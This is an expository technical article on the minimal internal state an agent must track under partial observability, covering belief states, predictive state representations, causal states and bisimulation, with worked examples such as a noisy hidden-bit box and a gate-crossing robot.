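# The minimal internal state an interacting agent must track

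## Internal state, and what makes it minimal

An agent's minimal internal state is the least information it must keep from its past to do a given job. How small this state can be is a question in reinforcement learning, control theory, robotics and the theory of computation, wherever an agent acts on a world it only partly observes. A thermostat needs no memory because the current temperature determines whether to heat, but a card player needs to remember played cards that are no longer visible, since they narrow down what the other players could hold.

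An agent here is anything that receives observations and takes actions. After each action, the world changes, partly by chance, and produces the next observation. The agent's history is the full record of its observations and actions so far: o₁, a₁, o₂, a₂, and so on up to the latest observation. A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action based on the history.

Two models of the world recur in the literature. In a Markov decision process (MDP), the world is always in one of a set of states, and the agent sees which one. The current state and the agent's action determine the probability of each next state and the expected reward, where a reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. Once the agent knows the current state, nothing earlier in its history improves its predictions. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) works the same way, except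 that the agent can't see the state and gets only observations that depend on the state and on chance. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) formulates the agent's usual aim as maximising the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a fixed factor between 0 and 1 for every step of delay.

An agent in a POMDP could base its policy on the whole history without losing anything, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. With two actions and two possible observations, there are 2 histories after the first observation, 8 after the second and 524,288 after the tenth.

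### Updating without the record

An internal state is what the agent keeps of its history. Formally, it is a function of the history that the agent can update using only the old value, the last action and the new observation, so that z′ = φ(z, a, o′) for some fixed rule φ. The whole history meets this condition, because the agent can append the new entries. So does a window of the last five observations, because the agent can drop the oldest and add the newest. The average of the last five observations does not, because updating it requires the value of the oldest one, which the average doesn't contain. Ni, Eysenbach and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging State and History Representations*, point out that recurrent neural networks meet the condition and transformers do not, because a transformer goes back to the earlier inputs at each step.

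Most of the difficulty lies in meeting this condition. *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains* (Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example. Gates divide a ring-shaped room into regions, and every region has one red gate and one green gate, so a robot that keeps going in one direction crosses red and green gates alternately. An observer sees only the colours and must say whether the robot has kept to one direction so far. Suppose the observer remembers only that the answer so far is yes, and the robot now crosses a green gate. The robot has turned back if the earlier colours were red, green, but has carried on if they were red, green, red. The old answer was yes in both cases, so the old answer and the new colour do not determine the new answer. The observer must also remember the colour of the last gate, and the smallest memory that works has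 four states: nothing seen yet, last gate red, last gate green, and turned back.

The memory an agent needs for its present action can be an even poorer guide to how much it must retain. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, describe a robot that gets an early cue about which way to grasp an object and which slot to put it in, then has to wait. It waits in the same way whatever the cue was, so its current action requires zero bits of memory (a bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question with even odds). Yet it must hold 2 bits until the grasp, then 1 until the placement, then none. If a display will show the slot again before the robot needs it, the robot can forget the slot in the meantime, so how much it must remember now also depends on what it will be able to observe later.

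Updating by itself is cheap, though. A state that never changes updates itself perfectly and, as Ni and colleagues remark, even predicts its own next value. An internal state has to be good for something, and it is sufficient if it loses nothing that a stated purpose needs. (The word varies between authors: Sakcak and colleagues use it for the updating property alone, which makes the constant state sufficient in their sense.)

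When the purpose is to earn reward, Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions that are together sufficient for an internal state. The internal state and the action must determine both the expected reward and the probability of each next internal state, whatever else the history contains. An agent with such a state can plan over it as if it were the visible state of an MDP, and does as well as any agent that remembers the whole history. The belief state, which is the probability distribution over hidden states given the history, always meets both conditions. A finite window of recent observations may not, because earlier observations can still matter.

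### Merging histories that no future separates

A sufficient state is minimal if it contains only the distinctions required for its purpose. In practice, two histories can share a state if no relevant future would distinguish them.

The simplest exact version concerns finite automata. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and then accepts or rejects it. The strings it accepts make up its language. For a given language, two strings u and v are equivalent if, for every continuation w, the strings uw and vw are both in the language or both outside it. John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in 1957 that some finite automaton recognises a language exactly when this relation has finitely many classes. Their result, the Myhill–Nerode theorem, also shows that the number of classes is the number of states in the smallest such automaton, and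 that any two smallest automata for the language differ only in the names of their states.

If two strings leave a machine in the same state, the machine gives the same answers for both after any continuation. Strings from different classes must therefore lead to different states, so no machine can have fewer states than there are classes. The classes themselves can serve as states, because the current class and the next symbol determine the next class. To see this, suppose u and v are equivalent and the next symbol is a. If some continuation w separated ua from va, then aw would separate u from v, contradicting their equivalence. This argument works because the definition of equivalence covers all continuations. Grouping strings only by their present answer doesn't guarantee that the current group and the next symbol determine the next group, which is why it failed in the gates example.

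The gate problem is the language of strings of r and g in which no letter appears twice in a row. The continuation r separates the string r from both the empty string and g, because rr is not in the language but r and gr are. The continuation g separates g from the empty string, because gg is not in the language but g is. A string that already contains a repeat stays outside the language whatever follows, so the empty continuation separates it from every string without a repeat. Every longer alternating string is equivalent to its last letter. This gives four classes, which correspond to the observer's four states.

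If the language is instead the strings with as many r's as g's, there are infinitely many classes. The continuation ggg completes rrr but not rrrrr, and a continuation chosen the same way separates any two runs of r's of different length. No finite automaton can therefore recognize the language, and the smallest sufficient memory is a running count of r's minus g's.

The same pattern holds for an agent, except that a continuation is a further stretch of actions and observations, and whatever the purpose makes relevant replaces accept or reject. Sakcak and colleagues rely on their earlier theorem that any labelling of histories has a coarsest refinement that updates itself, and that this refinement is unique up to the names of its states. *History-Dependent Recursive Preferences in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) contains a similar result for an agent whose preferences depend on its past.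 One grouping of histories is the coarsest recursive summary, and every other reachable recursive summary refines it.

The uniqueness of the minimal state depends on counting every continuation for every history. In an actual world, some continuations cannot follow some histories, and an agent need not prepare for those. Li and colleagues therefore compare two histories only on the continuations that can follow both, and show that the resulting relation may not be transitive. Suppose that histories A and C can each lead to a knock at the door but call for different responses to it, while no knock can follow B. B can share a state with A or with C, but A and C cannot share one. Grouping B with either one gives an equally small memory, so neither memory is canonical.

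### The box

A very small POMDP serves as a numerical example. A fair coin toss sets a hidden bit to 0 or 1. The agent takes readings of the bit, and each reading is right with probability 0.8, independently of the others. In the short version, the agent takes three readings and then makes one bet on the bit at even stakes. In the long version, the readings continue without limit, and the agent can also reset the bit with a new toss.

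Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes updating a belief as a recursion with two steps. The agent projects its old belief forward using the rule by which the world changes, then conditions on the new observation by Bayes' rule. In the short form the bit never changes, so only the conditioning changes the belief. The update is easiest to calculate in odds. A reading of 1 is four times as likely when the bit is 1 as when it is 0 (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds that the bit is 1 by four, and a reading of 0 divides them by four. The odds start at 1 to 1. After readings with d more ones than zeros, they are 4ᵈ to 1, and the belief that the bit is 1 is 4ᵈ/(1 + 4ᵈ). For d = 1, 2 and 3 this is 0.8, 0.941 and 0.985. Reversing the sign of d swaps the probabilities that the bit is 1 and that it is 0.

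At the moment of the bet the agent is in one of four positions:

| Ones among the three readings | d | Odds that the bit is 1 | Belief that the bit is 1 | Possible records | Probability of ending here |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 3 | 64 to 1 | 0.985 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 to 1 | 0.8 | 3 | 0.24 |
| 1 | −1 | 1 to 4 | 0.2 | 3 | 0.24 |
| 0 | −3 | 1 to 64 | 0.015 | 1 | 0.26 |

The eight possible records lead to only four beliefs, because the order of the readings makes no difference. To update the tally d, the agent only needs to add or subtract one after each reading.

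The best bet depends only on the sign of d. It is 1 if d is positive and 0 if d is negative, so one bit is enough to specify it. But the agent cannot work out the best bet by storing only one bit throughout. After two readings, it may have seen two ones, two zeros, or one of each. The third reading cannot change the bet in the first two cases, but it decides the bet in the last, so the agent needs three states at that point and only two at the end.

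### How to measure the size of a state

"Smallest" has at least three meanings in this literature, and they can disagree.

We can measure internal state by counting states. The agent's belief when it bets can take four values, so it needs four states at that moment. Counting gives a state that the agent enters once in a lifetime the same weight as one that it enters every minute.

Entropy, measured in bits, weights each state by how often it occurs. The four beliefs in the table have an entropy of 1.999 bits, slightly less than the 2 bits that four equally likely states would give, while the full record of three readings has 2.76 bits. *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex* (2025) calls the entropy over the states of a minimal predictive machine its statistical complexity. It calls the upper bound, reached when all states are equally likely, the topological complexity.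 The entropy depends on the machine's inputs. In the long form of the box, an agent that resets the bit before every reading holds only the beliefs 0.8 and 0.2, giving an entropy of exactly 1 bit. An agent that keeps taking readings without resetting the bit visits many more beliefs in the same box.

Dimension is the number of real numbers needed to write down the state. In the long form, d can grow without bound, so there are infinitely many possible beliefs, but each is a single number between 0 and 1. A belief over n hidden states takes n − 1 numbers. Sakcak and colleagues mention the Kalman filter, the standard estimator for linear systems with Gaussian noise, which has infinitely many possible beliefs and stores each as a mean and a covariance matrix. However, a low dimension doesn't guarantee a small memory, because one real number of unlimited precision can hold an entire history in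 its digits.

### Which futures are relevant

The test for merging histories doesn't define "relevant". *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Luo and Baltieri, 2026) treats the many criteria for grouping states as different choices about which aspects of behaviour to preserve. Three of these criteria matter most here.

On one view, the relevant future is what the agent would observe under any actions it might take. In the long form of the box, d = 1 and d = 3 are then different states because, if the agent leaves the bit alone, the next reading is a 1 with probability 0.68 in one case and 0.79 in the other. Every other pair of values of d also differs in this way, so the agent needs infinitely many states. The causal states of computational mechanics and the predictive states of reinforcement learning are groupings of this kind.

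The relevant future may instead be reward. If a lamp on the lid of the box blinks in a fixed pattern unconnected with the bit, an agent that must predict its observations has to track the pattern, but an agent that only bets on the bit can ignore it. Bisimulation is the strict form of this idea. It groups states that agree on immediate reward and on the chance of moving to each group. Ni and colleagues showed that a state that predicts both observations and rewards is always enough for the reward-based purposes, but a state that is enough for those purposes does not always predict both.

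The last candidate groups two histories together if the agent would go on to act the same way after both, whatever it then observed. This grouping can separate histories that the others treat as the same. Suppose an agent bets on 1 whenever it has seen an even number of ones. The records (1) and (1, 1, 0) both have d = 1 and give the same belief, but the agent bets differently after them, even though the distinction doesn't help it predict anything or earn more.

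*World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example close to the long form of the box. One action resets a hidden bit, the other holds it, and each step brings a noisy reading. Predicting the readings under arbitrary actions takes infinitely many states, because the belief can keep taking new values during a long run of holds. The example then adds a controller with three memory states, which resets the bit, holds it once or twice, and resets it again. Predicting this controller's actions takes only finitely many states, and so does predicting the joint stream of actions and readings that the pair produces.

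The three views partly answer different questions. Someone who wants an agent that can serve goals nobody has chosen yet has reason to ask what predicts the environment. A designer who has already fixed a reward can ask what is relevant to that reward, and someone studying a finished agent can ask what its behavior depends on. But the views are connected by the factual question of whether an agent that earns reward well enough, over a wide enough range of tasks, must end up with a state that predicts its environment, even if nobody asked for one.

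## The view that an agent must track whatever predicts its environment

An agent that knows how likely each sequence of observations is under every course of action open to it has everything its past could teach it about the consequences of its choices. *Closing the Learning-Planning Loop with Predictive State Representations* (2009) concludes that someone who knows the expected outcomes of all possible experiments on a system knows all there is to know about its state. On this view, two histories can share an internal state only if they lead to the same predictions about future observations under every course of action.

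The main argument for the view is that such a state serves any goal. Take a goal that gives a score to whatever happens from now on, and take any plan for pursuing it. The plan's expected score is a sum over possible futures:

expected score = Σ (score of the future) × P(the plan picks these actions, given the observations) × P(the world returns these observations, given the actions)

The goal fixes the first factor and the plan fixes the second, so the history affects a plan's expected score only through the third. If two histories agree on the third factor for every future, then for any goal, each plan has the same expected score after both histories, and the same plans are best after both.

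An agent that must be ready for any goal must also distinguish between histories that lead to different predictions. Suppose a certain sequence of actions produces a certain sequence of observations with probability 0.7 after one history and 0.4 after another. The agent can choose either a sure payment of 0.5 or a gamble that pays 1 if the actions produce those observations. It should gamble after the first history and take the sure payment after the second. An agent that had merged the two histories would get one of these choices wrong.

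This holds only if the goal is about the future and the agent predicts rewards as well as observations. The first condition fails if the goal is to take exactly ten readings in a lifetime, because the agent must then remember how many it has taken, even if the count doesn't help predict the world. On the second condition, *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) shows that a state which predicts only observations can misrepresent rewards, and that predicting rewards as well solves the problem. For example, if a silent switch on the box doubled the stakes of every bet without affecting the readings, a state built only to predict readings would merge histories that differ in how much the agent stands to win.

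### Why the belief state is enough

Control theorists reached a version of this view first. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, studied how to control a process whose state the controller can't fully observe. Smallwood and Sondik studied the case of finitely many hidden states in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (1973), using machine maintenance as their example. The solution is to replace the hidden state with the belief state.

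To see why this loses nothing, let b(s) be the probability that the hidden state is s. The expected reward of an action a is the sum of b(s) × r(s, a) over the hidden states, where r(s, a) is the expected reward of a in state s. The probability of each observation after a is a similar weighted sum, and Bayes' rule gives the new belief from the old belief, the action and the observation. So the belief and the action determine both the expected reward and the probability of each next belief, as Sinha and Mahajan's two conditions require.

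The rest of the argument works backwards from the last step, where the best action depends only on the belief. One step earlier, the agent compares actions by adding the expected immediate reward to the average value of its next belief, and both depend only on its present belief. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so the history affects the best action only through the belief.

Smallwood and Sondik also found that, with finitely many steps left, the best achievable expected payoff is a convex function of the belief, made of straight pieces. In the box example, suppose a correct bet wins 1 and a wrong bet loses 1, and let b be the belief that the bit is 1. An agent that bets at once on the likelier value expects |2b − 1|. If it can take one more reading first, it expects |b − 0.2| + |b − 0.8|, which equals 0.6 between b = 0.2 and b = 0.8 and |2b − 1| outside that range. The graph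 has three straight pieces, one for each sensible plan: bet on 0 regardless, bet on whatever the reading shows, or bet on 1 regardless. The extra reading adds 0.6 to the expected payoff at b = 0.5 but nothing at b = 0.8, because even a contrary reading would only bring the agent back to even odds.

### Predictive state representations

To hold a belief state, an agent needs a model of the hidden states. In *Predictive Representations of State* (2001), Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed representing state without hidden states, as a list of predictions about what the agent would observe if it took certain actions. They suggested that such a state might be easier to learn and less dependent on an accurate model given in advance.

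Singh, James and Rudary (2012) derived the idea in *Predictive State Representations*, first presented in 2004, from a single infinite table whose columns are tests. A test t is a planned sequence of actions together with a possible sequence of observations. Its prediction p(t | h) is the probability of getting those observations if the agent carries out those actions after the history h. The prediction does not depend on how likely the agent is to choose those actions.

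The table has a row for every history h and a column for every test t, with p(t | h) as the entry. The top row, for the empty history, determines all the others, because p(t | h) = p(ht)/p(h) and both p(ht) and p(h) appear in the top row. Singh and colleagues call the table the system-dynamics matrix and regard it as the system itself, not a model of it, because it assumes only that time is discrete and that there are finitely many actions and observations.

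For the long form of the box, let H1 be the test "hold the bit and read a 1", H0 "hold the bit and read a 0", and R1 "reset the bit and read a 1". H1H1 means holding twice and reading a 1 both times, and H0H1 means reading a 0 and then a 1. Histories with the same tally d of ones minus zeros since the last reset have identical rows, so one row for each tally is enough:

| Tally d | H1 | H0 | R1 | H1H1 | H0H1 |
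| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −1 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.235 | 0.5 | 0.605 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.791 | 0.209 | 0.5 | 0.631 | 0.16 |

The first two columns determine the others. In every row, R1 is 0.5 × H1 + 0.5 × H0, H0H1 is 0.16 × H1 + 0.16 × H0, and H1H1 is 0.84 × H1 − 0.16 × H0. Every longer test is also a fixed weighted sum of H1 and H0. In linear algebra terms, the matrix has rank 2.

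Singh and colleagues call the rank of the matrix the linear dimension of the system. If the rank is k, one can choose k tests, called core tests, whose columns generate all the rest. The predictions for the core tests after a history h make up the predictive state at h. For any other test t, the prediction p(t | h) is a weighted sum of these k predictions, with weights m(t) that are the same after every history. An agent that holds the k predictions can therefore use the weights to compute the prediction for any of the infinitely many tests.

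It can also keep those numbers up to date. Suppose the agent takes action a and observes o. The new prediction for a core test q is

p(q | hao) = p(aoq | h) / p(ao | h)

Both terms on the right are predictions of tests from the old history, so the agent can calculate them from its old predictive state. In the box, let x be the prediction for H1. The prediction for H0 is always 1 − x, so x determines both. If the agent holds the bit, the new value of x is (x − 0.16)/x after reading a 1 and 0.16/(1 − x) after reading a 0. After a reset, x is 0.68 if the reading is 1 and 0.32 if it is 0. Starting from 0.5, two ones in a row take x to 0.68 and then 0.765, as in the table. An agent could apply these rules without knowing that there is a hidden bit.

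The rank cannot exceed the number of hidden states in any POMDP that describes the system. For a POMDP with k hidden states, we can write a smaller table with one row per hidden state and one column per test, giving the probability of each test when the world starts in that state. An agent with history h doesn't know the hidden state, so its prediction for a test is the average of the k entries in that test's column, weighted by its belief. Each row of the infinite matrix is thus a weighted sum of the same k rows, so the matrix has rank at most k. In the box, the two rows that generate every row of the matrix have 0.2 and 0.8 in the H1 column.

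Littman and colleagues had already shown that a linear predictive state never needs more predictions than the smallest POMDP has states. A POMDP, however, can need more states than a linear predictive state needs predictions. Singh and colleagues point to a system devised by Jaeger that has linear dimension 3 but that no POMDP with finitely many states can reproduce. They attribute the difference to the fact that the weights in a predictive state can be negative, like the −0.16 above, while a POMDP's transition probabilities cannot.

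An agent can sometimes track fewer numbers than the linear dimension. Singh and colleagues discuss a world of five positions in a row. One action, float, moves the agent left or right at random and always gives the observation 0. The other, reset, returns it to the far right and gives a 1 only if it was already there. A linear predictive state needs five core tests, but two predictions are enough if the agent may combine them nonlinearly. The difference can be exponential. If the agent can rotate a ring of k bits but can see and flip only the bit at one position, a linear predictive state needs 2ᵏ core tests and a nonlinear one needs k + 1, which for ten bits is 1,024 and 11.

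The choice of core tests is also partly arbitrary. In the box, H1 and R1 would work as well as H1 and H0. *PAC Reinforcement Learning for Predictive State Representations* (2022) allows core sets with more tests than the rank, and calls a set minimum when its size equals the rank. But every core set groups the histories the same way, because two histories have the same predictive state exactly when their rows in the matrix are identical.

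### Causal states and the epsilon-transducer

Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of statistical physics and measures the structure of random processes, starts from this grouping. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, extended it to systems that turn a stream of inputs into a stream of outputs. For an agent's environment, the inputs are the agent's actions and the outputs are its observations. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent if

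P(future outputs | future inputs, h) = P(future outputs | future inputs, h′)

for every sequence of future inputs. The classes of equivalent histories are the causal states. The epsilon-transducer is the machine that has these classes as its states and that gives, for each state and input, the probability of each output and of the move to each next state. Because the definition conditions on the inputs, it doesn't matter which inputs are common. (A state that has to predict only under the actions a particular agent actually takes can be smaller.)

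The number of causal states depends on how many differences between histories matter for prediction, not on how random the output is. Barnett and Crutchfield describe a channel that ignores its input and outputs a fair coin toss each time. Its output is unpredictable, but it has only one causal state because every history gives the same prediction. A channel that outputs its previous input is perfectly predictable but has two causal states.

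Causal states can also be far more compact than a window of recent events. One of the channels in the same paper depends on the number of ones in the input since the last zero. It copies its input if that number is even and outputs a random bit if it is odd. A window of past inputs and outputs, however long, may not show whether the number is even or odd, but two causal states are enough to keep track of it.

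Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the epsilon-transducer is the smallest machine of its kind and the only one of that size. The proof resembles that of the Myhill–Nerode theorem, with probabilities in place of accept and reject.

The current causal state, the input and the output together determine the next causal state. Suppose histories h and h′ are equivalent. Then, for the same inputs, the probability of output y followed by any further outputs is the same after either history, and so is the probability of y alone. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the probability of the further outputs once the agent has seen y. This is also the same for both histories, so they remain equivalent. The division is undefined if y has probability zero, but then y never occurs.

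If a rival grouping of histories predicts as well as the full record, each of its classes must lie inside a single causal state, apart from histories that together have probability zero. Histories from two different causal states give different forecasts for some inputs, and a class that contained both would have to use a weighted average of those forecasts. The entropy of that average is strictly higher than the average entropy of the separate forecasts, so the rival would predict worse than the full record. An agent in the box that merged d = 1 with d = 3 would lose accuracy in this way.

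Minimality follows because each rival state belongs to only one causal state, so the rival state determines the causal state. A quantity determined by another can't have more entropy than it, so the causal state has no more entropy than the rival state, whatever inputs drive the system. If the two entropies are equal and finite, the causal state also determines the rival state, and the two groupings differ only in the names of their states.

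Barnett and Crutchfield work with processes that have been running forever, so they have to set aside histories of probability zero. An agent's histories are grouped into causal states in the same way, but the agent has a first step, and its early histories can add causal states that it passes through only once.

Each tally has a different row in the box's matrix, so the box has infinitely many causal states, one for each distinct row. Its linear dimension, the number of linearly independent rows, is only 2.

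### Generating a world and tracking it

The box also has only two hidden states, and a programmer could simulate it with one stored bit and a source of random numbers. This does not conflict with the minimality of the epsilon-transducer, because simulating the box is easier than the agent's task.

In *AI in a vat*, Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) study the difference. They want to test AI agents before release in simulated worlds that take little computation to run, and they ask how small such a world can be if no agent inside it could tell it from the original. They count as a world model any process that produces outcomes with the right probabilities for every sequence of actions. They call a world model predictive if its state contains no information about future outcomes beyond what the history of actions and outcomes contains. The hidden bit is not predictive in this sense, because someone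 who could see it would forecast the next reading with 80% accuracy from the start, when the agent's history gives only even odds.

Their main theorem on this question is that every predictive model reduces to the epsilon-transducer by bisimulation, which here means merging states that agree on the next outcome and on the chance of moving to each group of merged states. A predictive model's state by definition adds nothing to a forecast made from the full history, and the history adds nothing to a forecast made from the state, because the model generates its outcomes from the state alone. So a state gives the same forecasts as any history that could have led to it, and merging the states with equal forecasts leaves exactly one for each causal state.

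Two agents can therefore represent the same world differently and still share a minimal state. One might keep beliefs about two hidden values and the other about twenty, but if both predict perfectly, they have the same states and transitions once the distinctions that don't affect any forecast are removed.

Sometimes this makes the tracker much smaller than the physical world. Rosas and colleagues describe a robot with a deck of 13 cards, which it can shuffle or cycle by moving the front card to the back. The robot sees only the color of the top card. The deck has 13!, or about 6 billion, arrangements, which they replace with roughly 13² states by counting the red and black cards seen since the last shuffle. That is too few states. The counts predict the next card during the first pass through the deck, but the cards then repeat in the same order, so a state that predicts the result of every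 test must also record the order of the colors. This takes at most 16,383 states, still far fewer than 13!.

In the box, by contrast, generating the behavior takes two states and tracking it takes infinitely many. Suppose the hidden bit is 1, and the agent resets it and reads a 1. The new bit is probably 1 but could be 0, so the old hidden state, the action and the reading do not determine the new hidden state. A simulator picks the new state at random. An observer cannot see that choice and must track the probability of each state, and those probabilities can keep taking new values. Barnett and Crutchfield call a machine unifilar when its state, input and output do determine its next state. Once an observer has found the current state of a unifilar machine, it never loses track of it.

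They give another example of this contrast, a channel that two hidden states generate but that has infinitely many causal states. The entropy of its causal states is still finite, at about 2.71 bits, compared with 1 bit for the hidden states. Similarly, if the agent with the box tosses a fair coin before each reading to decide whether to reset the bit, its causal state has a long-run entropy of about 2.78 bits, while the hidden bit has 1 bit. This entropy is finite because d rarely gets far from zero, staying between −3 and 3 about 94% of the time. In other systems, though, Rosas and colleagues note that a finite generator can have causal states that fill the space of beliefs with intricate fractal patterns.

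Finding the smallest generator is harder than finding the smallest tracker. Bisimulation merges two hidden states if they give the same probabilities to all futures, but it can't remove a state whose probabilities are a combination of those of several others. For example, a model of the box might have a third hidden state, "not yet tossed", in which the coin lands just before the next reading. No two of the three states give the same probabilities, so bisimulation keeps all three. But the probabilities for "not yet tossed" are halfway between those for 0 and 1, so a modeler can drop that state and choose 0 or 1 at random instead.

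The box's two hidden states cannot be reduced to one. Rosas and colleagues test for this by listing the probabilities of each sequence of outcomes from each hidden state and counting how many of the resulting vectors are linearly independent. If the count equals the number of hidden states, no model with ordinary probabilities can use fewer states. The vectors for H1 and H0 are (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2), which are linearly independent, so the count is 2.

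Dropping a state is harder when the combination includes negative weights, because nobody can choose a state with probability −0.2. Rosas and colleagues know of no general method for finding the smallest ordinary generator. They show that allowing the model to use quasi-probabilities, which sum to one but may be negative, removes the difficulty. The model still gives correct, non-negative probabilities for everything the agent can observe, and a standard matrix decomposition always finds the smallest such model. The negative weights in a linear predictive state serve a similar purpose.

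The states of such a model, however, lose their meaning. One can't run the model and watch it move from state to state, because a state can't be drawn from a distribution with negative entries. The model therefore can't show which situation the simulated world is in, or which one led to an accident. Rosas and colleagues present this as a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability, and they recommend the epsilon-transducer to anyone studying what an agent could learn from its interactions.

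None of these ways of simplifying the generator help the agent, because it never sees the hidden bit and so can't store it. An agent that has to answer every test perfectly needs at least the causal states, however simple the mechanism that produces its observations.

### What one task leaves unused

An obvious objection is that hardly any agent has to answer every test. Suppose the box's agent will take n more readings of the same bit and then make a single even bet. The exact tally matters only if those readings could reverse the lead. They can reduce a lead of n or more to a tie at worst, so the agent can treat all such leads alike and needs only 2n + 1 states when n readings remain. With one reading left, the three states match the three straight pieces of the payoff graph. The predictive state still separates d = 40 from d = 41, which makes no difference to this agent and almost none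 to any other.

The predictive state also has to track irrelevant patterns, such as the blinking lamp, and these multiply the number of states the agent needs. If one lamp blinks in a pattern of five steps and another in a pattern of seven, the agent needs 35 times as many states once it has worked out where each lamp is in its cycle. A lamp that flickers purely at random adds no states, since it has a single causal state, but most environments are full of irrelevant things that do follow a pattern.

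The usual reply is that tasks change. Suppose the agent kept only the sign of d, and someone then offers a bet that is worth taking only if the agent is at least 95% sure. It should accept if d = 3, where its belief is 0.985, and decline if d = 2, where its belief is 0.941. The sign is the same in both cases, and the agent can't recover d because it no longer has the readings. If it had kept d, it could still compute the sign when needed. For any two tallies, there are odds at which the right decision differs, so an agent that may face a bet at any odds needs to distinguish every causal state.

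The strength of this reply depends on the world and the range of tasks. If the bit doesn't change, an agent facing a new kind of bet can often take more readings and recover the information it discarded, though this takes some time. It can't recover information about something it could observe only once. Few agents will face bets at all odds, so a modest range of tasks may require a modest number of extra distinctions.

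The case for keeping everything that predicts the environment is strongest when someone else will decide what matters. Rosas and colleagues consider such a case. A tester who knows neither an agent's goals nor its policy can't tell which distinctions the agent will act on, so the simulated world has to reproduce all of them accurately.

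## The view that an agent need track only what bears on reward

If the designer has already chosen the reward, the agent can forget a great deal, including the lamp on the lid of the box. To choose an action after a history h, it needs only Q*(h, a), the expected sum of future rewards if it takes action a now and acts as well as possible from then on. If two histories give every action the same value, the agent loses nothing by choosing the same action after both, even if it would predict quite different observations after each.

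*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) describes the general case. Suppose the world's state has two parts that change independently once the agent has acted, and only the first part affects reward. An agent that tracks only the first part can plan perfectly, even though it can't predict its next observation, which shows both parts. Symmetry can also reduce what an agent must track. If swapping every position s for −s leaves all rewards and transition probabilities unchanged, the agent needs to know only its distance from zero.

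An agent rarely knows the values Q* in advance and has to work them out from the rewards and transitions, so the safest way to group states preserves both.

### Bisimulation

Researchers first worked this out for MDPs, where the agent sees the state. Let R(s, a) be the expected immediate reward for action a in state s, and let P(s, a, G) be the total probability that a leads from s to some state in the group G. A grouping is a bisimulation if any two states s₁ and s₂ in the same group satisfy

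R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(s₁, a, G) = P(s₂, a, G)

for every action a and every group G. The standard reference for this definition is a 2003 article by Givan, Dean and Greig.

The condition refers to the groups themselves, so it is easy to check for a given grouping but doesn't directly produce one. Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, adapted a method for minimising automata to find one. Their method starts by grouping states with the same immediate rewards, then splits any group whose members differ in their chance of reaching some other group, and stops when no group needs splitting.

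Take a machine that is new, worn, failing or broken, with a lamp that alternates between red and green. This gives eight states. Running the machine pays 1 unless it is broken, when it pays nothing. Each run has a 0.5 chance of moving a machine that still works to the next worse condition. A repair costs 1 and makes the machine new. The method goes through these steps:

| Step | Reason for the split | Groups |
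| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | Running pays 1 or 0 | new, worn or failing; broken |
| First split | A run breaks a failing machine with probability 0.5, but never a new or worn one | new or worn; failing; broken |
| Second split | A run takes a worn machine to failing with probability 0.5, but never a new one | new; worn; failing; broken |

No split separates red from green, so four groups replace the eight states. Each split compares states one step further ahead than the last. New and worn machines give the same reward now and can't break on the next run, so the difference between them appears only two steps later.

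Dean and Givan prove that this procedure always reaches the coarsest grouping that respects the initial one, and that this grouping is unique. An optimal policy for the reduced MDP is also optimal for the original. The number of splits can't exceed the number of final groups. But if the states are combinations of many variables and the program describes groups by logical formulas, finding the coarsest grouping is NP-hard, so no known method solves all such problems in reasonable time.

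### Coarser groupings

Bisimulation keeps more information than an agent needs to act well. Li, Walsh and Littman (2006), in *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs*, defined five ways to group states, which the table lists from finest to coarsest. Qπ(s, a) is the expected sum of rewards if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy π. V*(s) is the largest value of Q*(s, a) over all actions a.

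The groupings differ, for example, in which rooms they can merge with a room A that has a button. Pressing the button gives a reward of 10, leaving gives none, and either action ends the task. Later rewards count as much as immediate ones. For each grouping, the last column describes a room that it can merge with A but that the finer groupings can't.

| Grouping | Condition for s₁ and s₂ to share a group | Room it can merge with A |
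| --- | --- | --- |
| Model-irrelevance (bisimulation) | R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a) and P(s₁, a, G) = P(s₂, a, G) for all a and G | B: like A, with different wallpaper |
| Qπ-irrelevance | Qπ(s₁, a) = Qπ(s₂, a) for all a and π | C: after a press, the 10 arrives one step later whatever the agent does |
| Q*-irrelevance | Q*(s₁, a) = Q*(s₂, a) for all a | D: a press pays nothing but leads into room A |
| a*-irrelevance | Q*(s₁, a*) = V*(s₁) = V*(s₂) = Q*(s₂, a*) for some a* | E: a press pays 10, leaving pays 3 |
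| π*-irrelevance | Q*(s₁, a*) = V*(s₁) and Q*(s₂, a*) = V*(s₂) for some a* | F: a press pays 2, leaving pays nothing |

In the last two rows, the same action a* must work for the whole group. In the second row, the policies must act the same way throughout each group, because a policy that acted differently in two identical rooms could itself create a difference between them.

Model-irrelevance preserves the rewards and transitions of each step. Qπ-irrelevance preserves the value of every policy, and Q*-irrelevance preserves the value of every action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards. D can join A only at the third level, Q*-irrelevance, because pressing the button in D earns nothing under a policy that leaves room A. The a* grouping preserves the best action and its value, and the π* grouping preserves only the best action.

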